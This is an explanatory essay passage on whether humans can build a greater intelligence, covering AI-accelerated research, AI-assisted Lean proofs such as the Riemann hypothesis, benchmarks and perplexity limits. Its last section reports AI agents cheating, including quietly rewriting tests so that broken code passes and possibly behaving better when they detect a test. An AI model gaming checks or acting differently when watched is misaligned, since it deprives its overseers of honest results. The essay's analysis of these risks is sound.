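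Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together.

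His main target is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Apart from the difficulty of finding new ideas, he gives several reasons to doubt it:

- One slow step can hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.
- Growth uses up resources and eventually runs into physical laws. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
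- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady, linear improvement. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate.
- Fast growth often slows down. In 1960, one famous model of world population, based on the trend at the time, predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

The third reason is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used. Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Constant gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether intelligence is more like the rating or the odds.

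The other reasons are strong grounds for not assuming an intelligence explosion, but they have little bearing on whether humans can build the first intelligence greater than their own. Even the series with shrinking gains goes well past the human level. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

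### Has AI research slowed down?

Most measures of AI research show continued progress, whereas we would expect to see signs of slowing by now if it were about to stall. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train could be matched by one that took about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ a year later and $3 \times 10^{24}$ the year after that.

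Kaplan wrote that recent gains in what models can do have come mainly from better algorithms. This helps explain how Anthropic could train most of its 2026 models, including some that surpassed all earlier models, with so little computing. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

New methods have sometimes brought sudden improvements. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a scale that combines many benchmarks. The later models improved because of reinforcement learning. In this case the models did resemble Grace's broken rocket car in one way, since researchers got much more out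 of them without first making them better at predicting text.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar change to April 2024, when the best scores on its own combined index began to rise 90% faster. Text prediction has also improved more quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at the errors that 13 OpenAI models made in predicting the company's own computer code. The error score fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year and one company's data, so it may not last. Anthropic showed no sign of a stall either. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model that the company had in November scored well above its best public one.

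Progress can stay fast even as new ideas get harder to find. For forty years, companies kept chips improving at a steady rate by hiring more researchers, even as research productivity fell sharply. AI companies have also greatly increased their staff and spending, and their research could be getting less productive too.

### When machines do the research

AI companies can now increase their research effort by having AI do some of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, and Claude then rated how far AI had taken over each kind of work. In August 2026 Claude led about 26%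 of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At the second-highest level of the scale, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work had reached the highest level, at which people are not involved.

A model is not an ideal judge of its own contribution, and these ratings don't show whether research is going any faster. The amount of code a company produces is an uncertain guide too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered what an eightfold increase in code would mean for researchers. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, while researchers spent much of the time they saved on other work because extra code was of little use to them. Or AI might have helped much less with coding, and researchers wrote more code because it was very valuable.

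The best evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

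These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

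If the pace did double, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose 40% of the earlier progress came from computing and 60% from methods. To double the total without speeding up the growth in computing, methods would have to contribute 160%, which is about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
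2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by experimental computing. With the same computing, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

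Anthropic employees informally reported a similar figure of about twelve times. This is weak support, since people have trouble judging their own speed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Cotra's third step applies to AI the pattern that Bloom and his colleagues found. Ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Human hiring could never keep growing at 7% a year, but a company can add AI researchers as quickly as it can supply them with chips. The model in Cotra's second step shows where this might stop working, because a hundred times the labour with the same computing makes discovery only ten times as fast. In reality, experiments could become an even tighter bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,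 reports that METR's evaluators looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the following year and found none, although Anthropic redacted that part of METR's analysis.

Research done by AI is still evidence of human inventiveness, because people made those systems and a scaffolded mind includes its tools. In the two-threshold model, AI that helps with research increases $T$ even if the AI itself is well below $G$. Humans may therefore be able to build a greater intelligence with help from lesser machines, even if they could never have done it alone.

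### Electricity, chips and money

Research could also stall because of physical constraints, even if people still have ideas. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. Thorstad thinks people could speed up some of this work, but not make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight. Packing more transistors into the same area has also meant putting more energy through each chip, and a chip can take only so much before it overheats.

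Money could run short too, since a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. If AI earned less than investors expected, they could refuse to pay for more factories and computers, much as the government stopped paying for Babbage's engine.

A financial crash would slow research, but companies would still have the chips they had already bought. If training continued to become six times as efficient each year, companies could train much better models on the same chips. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly, because a growing supply of computing for experiments helped researchers find past improvements. These limits are practical, and a ten-year shortage would not show that humans could never build a greater intelligence.

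### Choosing to stop

People may also stop research on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how well their models may predict text. No company would go past a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Later that month, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, which Faisal attributes to concern about AI that improves itself.

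From the outside, a deliberate pause could look the same as a failure, since no better models would appear in either case. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that under a limit like Pachocki's, companies could keep improving their algorithms without using them to train better models. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, its models could very quickly get close to where they would have been without the pause. A company that had stopped because it ran out of ideas would have no unused improvements like these.

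## Have humans already built a greater intelligence, and how could they tell?

Companies that agree to stop before building a greater intelligence need a way to tell how close they are, and they could already have built one. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. To decide whether such a model is more intelligent than they are, people have to judge work they had not managed to do themselves.

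### Why checking is easier than finding

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed an audience that a certain 21-digit number is the product of two smaller ones:

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but a patient child could check them in an afternoon with one long multiplication, without knowing how he found them.

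Proofs are easier to check than to find, for much the same reason as the wedding guest lists are. A proof is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Much of a mathematician's skill goes into choosing the steps, and a checker needs none of that skill.

Published proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in, so only experts can check them, and experts make mistakes. A formal proof includes every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

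Writing a formal proof used to take a huge amount of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the best simple estimate is about 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

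On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. By the next day, dozens of people had run the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. One independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

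Proof checkers can have bugs, so the mathematicians used several. A false proof that slips through a bug in one checker will probably fail in another that someone else wrote separately. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI told to write a proof might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner had never seen one do so unasked. His own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. It also accepted Alpöge's proof, which leaves very little doubt that the proof is correct.

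Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. People are evidently not good at judging how far machines are from human ability.

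It is less clear how much of the achievement is Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

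A human may also have proved the hypothesis alone. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still checking it in late November. If it is correct, a person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's part in the other proof would be evidence of great speed and skill but not of an ability that people lack.

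### What a checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to judge whether the statement is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, concerns whole numbers greater than zero. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false, because the number system it uses includes zero:

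$$0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$$

Lean accepts those two lines as a meaningful statement, but no valid proof of it exists. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

This happened with Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of physicists' account of the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI had submitted a proof that such a theory exists in an exact mathematical sense. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists who reviewed the submission wrote stronger tests, which it passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker would not detect.

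Some statements are much easier to judge than others. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, is harder to judge. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and when Xena's post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

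People can also mistake what a proof covers. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with formal proofs in Lean. For about 38 of those 290, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### Work that experts can barely read

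One of those papers was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring the dots in a diagram. Lines join some of the dots, and each line has a rule by which the colour of either dot determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one dot and following the lines from there. The problem gets much harder when no colouring obeys all the rules. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a diagram in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%.

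OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model. The day after their release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by any human yet. He quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She called the central construction "alien craziness" and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She had to ask another OpenAI model to piece together one of the paper's main claims from passages scattered throughout the text.

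Human experts had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. They might have settled the conjecture eventually, though probably in a very different way.

Experts could easily have set aside a paper like the one Moshkovitz described as the work of a crank. The Lean version gave them a reason to take it seriously before they understood it. In a field with no proof checker, people might dismiss work better than their own as nonsense. Hutter imagined roughly this happening to people who watched his society of software minds.

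People can be certain that a proof is correct and still not understand why the theorem is true. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the Riemann proof still lacked a complete human account. Mathematicians want that understanding as well as the proof, so a machine that proves theorems without explaining them has done only part of a great mathematician's work.

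### Scores on tests

Benchmarks cover more kinds of work than famous theorems do, and they give results that people can compare over time:

| Test | What the system has to do | Earlier best score | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | complete real freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
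| Humanity's First Exam | answer questions that people find easy | none | 96% to 98% on one try, 86% when answers must be consistent |

According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath math test, and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish good systems from better ones. It can show that a system has reached a certain level, but not how far above that level the system is.

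The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Judges compare each result with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

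The human level on this test is probably somewhere between 50% and 100%. If two freelancers are equally good and never tie, each will beat the other half the time, and ties raise the share of jobs on which each matches or beats the other. So Claude, at 41.3%, is closer to the human level than it would be if that level were 100%. But the test compares Claude with the professional who did the job, who was probably not the best in the world. A greater intelligence should win most of the time even against the best.

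The score has risen by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 20 more months, but the remaining projects may well be the hardest.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests whether AI models fail on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built its 544 questions by starting with ones that some model had got wrong. They tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

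If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get five answers in a row right with probability

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

Over 100 such steps, the chance of no mistake would be about 5%. This may be part of why a system can solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath and still fail at most freelance projects. A long project has many easy steps, and one bad mistake can ruin the result unless the system notices it. The questions came from known failures, though, so a system would probably make fewer mistakes on typical easy tasks.

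### Which kind of greater intelligence exists?

A machine can be a greater intelligence in a narrow sense if it beats the best humans at one kind of task. Chess and Go programs did that long ago, but theorem proving is far broader than any board game. In a few months of 2026, AI systems settled more famous open problems than most great mathematicians do in a lifetime. Although it is unclear how much Alpöge helped Claude, it is fair to conclude that machines now prove theorems better than the best humans. They are not clearly better at the rest of mathematics, such as choosing what to study and explaining the results.

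In the broad sense, a greater intelligence must do better than the best humans on most intellectual tasks, and no published result shows that any system does. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of an ordinary professional on most of the freelance projects. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the public scores may be somewhat out of date.

Many people expected a greater intelligence, in the broad sense, to exist by the time a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland had once told a reporter that if an AI ever did it, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". After checking the proof, he called it a human triumph. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky still considers the proof the warning sign that people had agreed on in advance. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but suggests that a machine could also struggle to plan a wedding even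 if it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that people should expect such a mixture. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and a very different pattern "strange intelligence". Humans, for example, recognise a friend's face effortlessly but can't remember a twenty-digit number. A machine built differently will be good and bad at different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel named everyday visual scenes as a weakness of AI nine months before Humanity's First Exam found most of its errors in such scenes.

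They also reject the idea that all minds fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. Any such scale has to combine scores on many kinds of task, and the result depends on how much each kind counts. Suppose a person and a machine get these scores, which are invented for the example:

| | Proofs | Client projects | Everyday pictures | Average | Average if proofs count double | Average if projects count double |
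|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 90 | 99 | 76 | 67 | 80 |
| Machine | 98 | 41 | 90 | 76 | 82 | 68 |

They tie if every task counts equally, and either can win if one kind of task counts double. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every choice of weights is arbitrary, including the one in Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives more weight to simpler environments.

By their argument, a machine's failure at something a child could do doesn't alone show that it lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. A machine's high score on an IQ test shows little beyond its skill at IQ tests. In people, such scores may go along with other abilities, but nobody can assume the same of machines.

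Even without a single scale, one mind can be more intelligent than another. If a machine did better than the best humans on every task that people cared about, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. If it did better on 99% of them, only a very odd choice of weights would put humans ahead. The weights matter a lot today because machines are far ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as human brains work differently from AI. They may be right, but those advantages could be in things that few people care about.

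### Can predicting text measure intelligence?

The limits that Pachocki proposed on text prediction rely on a score called perplexity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested in late November 2026 that companies use it to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. If a model gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

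$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, for example, has a perplexity of $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$, the same as if it had given four words equal probability each time.

Perplexity has real advantages. It needs no list of tasks, no judges and no exam questions that soon become too easy, and a company can measure it while a model is still in training. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised several objections to it a few days later, while publishing his company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI:

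- It misses much of what makes models capable, as the gains from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 showed.
- Companies could easily game it. For instance, a company could leave certain kinds of text out of the training data, so that the model predicted the test passages badly while remaining just as good at everything else.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving the score that the limit applies to.

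Perplexity also can't show where the human level is, which is a serious problem for a limit on exceeding that level. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play a game of guessing the next word, and the players did worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, machines overtook people years before any of them could do a freelancer's job. People are good at writing text that makes sense, but they never need to put a probability on every possible next word.

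Perplexity is useful for comparing models that different companies trained in similar ways, and it could give early warning of a sudden improvement. But treating a model's perplexity score as its level of intelligence would be a mistake.

### Judging work that has no test

Most of what people want from a greater intelligence can't be tested with a proof checker or a benchmark. Suppose a machine recommends a new economic policy, and the best economists can't follow its reasoning. They could ask it to predict next year's unemployment and prices, and compare its record with theirs. They wouldn't need to understand its method, but they would have to wait a year for each result, and the economy might do well for reasons unrelated to the policy.

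Humans could also look for contradictions in the machine's answers. If it supports a policy when the benefits come first in a question, but opposes it when the drawbacks come first in the same question, at least one answer is wrong. Humans can detect this kind of error without knowing which answer is wrong, but a machine that answers consistently may still be wrong.

Another method is to have a second machine criticise the first. A person who could never judge a 500-page plan may be able to confirm that page 40 contradicts page 310, once a critic has pointed it out. This turns part of the problem back into checking flaws instead of finding them. The method fails when both machines miss the same flaw, which is fairly likely if they learned from the same data.

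Gödel thought that people could come to trust a machine by checking enough of its results. The number of checks they would need is not especially large. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

After 300 checks without a mistake, people could be fairly confident that a machine's error rate on similar tasks is below 1%. But the tasks people can't check may be different, so a machine that is reliable on problems with known answers might do much worse on problems nobody has solved.

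Being better at some tasks partly means being judged better by humans. If no reader would ever enjoy a machine's novels, the machine is not good at writing novels for people, however clever the books are. A machine could not be better than humans at such a task if nobody could recognise that it was.

### Capable machines that cheat

People who imagine a greater intelligence usually imagine one that does what they ask. Builders could create a machine with the ability they imagined that still doesn't do what they ask. For instance, a programmer might ask a machine to fix a program that fails its tests, and the machine might quietly rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

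The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these rates in early December 2026:

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The most capable models cheated least, which is encouraging because it means that more ability doesn't have to bring worse conduct. But the cheating rates of two models from the same company differed by almost 55 percentage points, so a company's methods don't guarantee good conduct. The low rates may also understate how often the best models cheat outside tests, because a model that can detect a test might behave better during it. Even at the low rate seen in these scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat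 about 80 times a day if a company ran it 10,000 times a day.

Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. A system that finds a benchmark's answers online may score as well as one that works them out, and a system given a freelance project may submit work that only looks finished.

Formal proofs are the safest case, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the machine that wrote it was honest. But a company that asks a machine for a ten-year business plan has to trust that the machine was trying to write a good one, and a perfect score in mathematics is no evidence of that.
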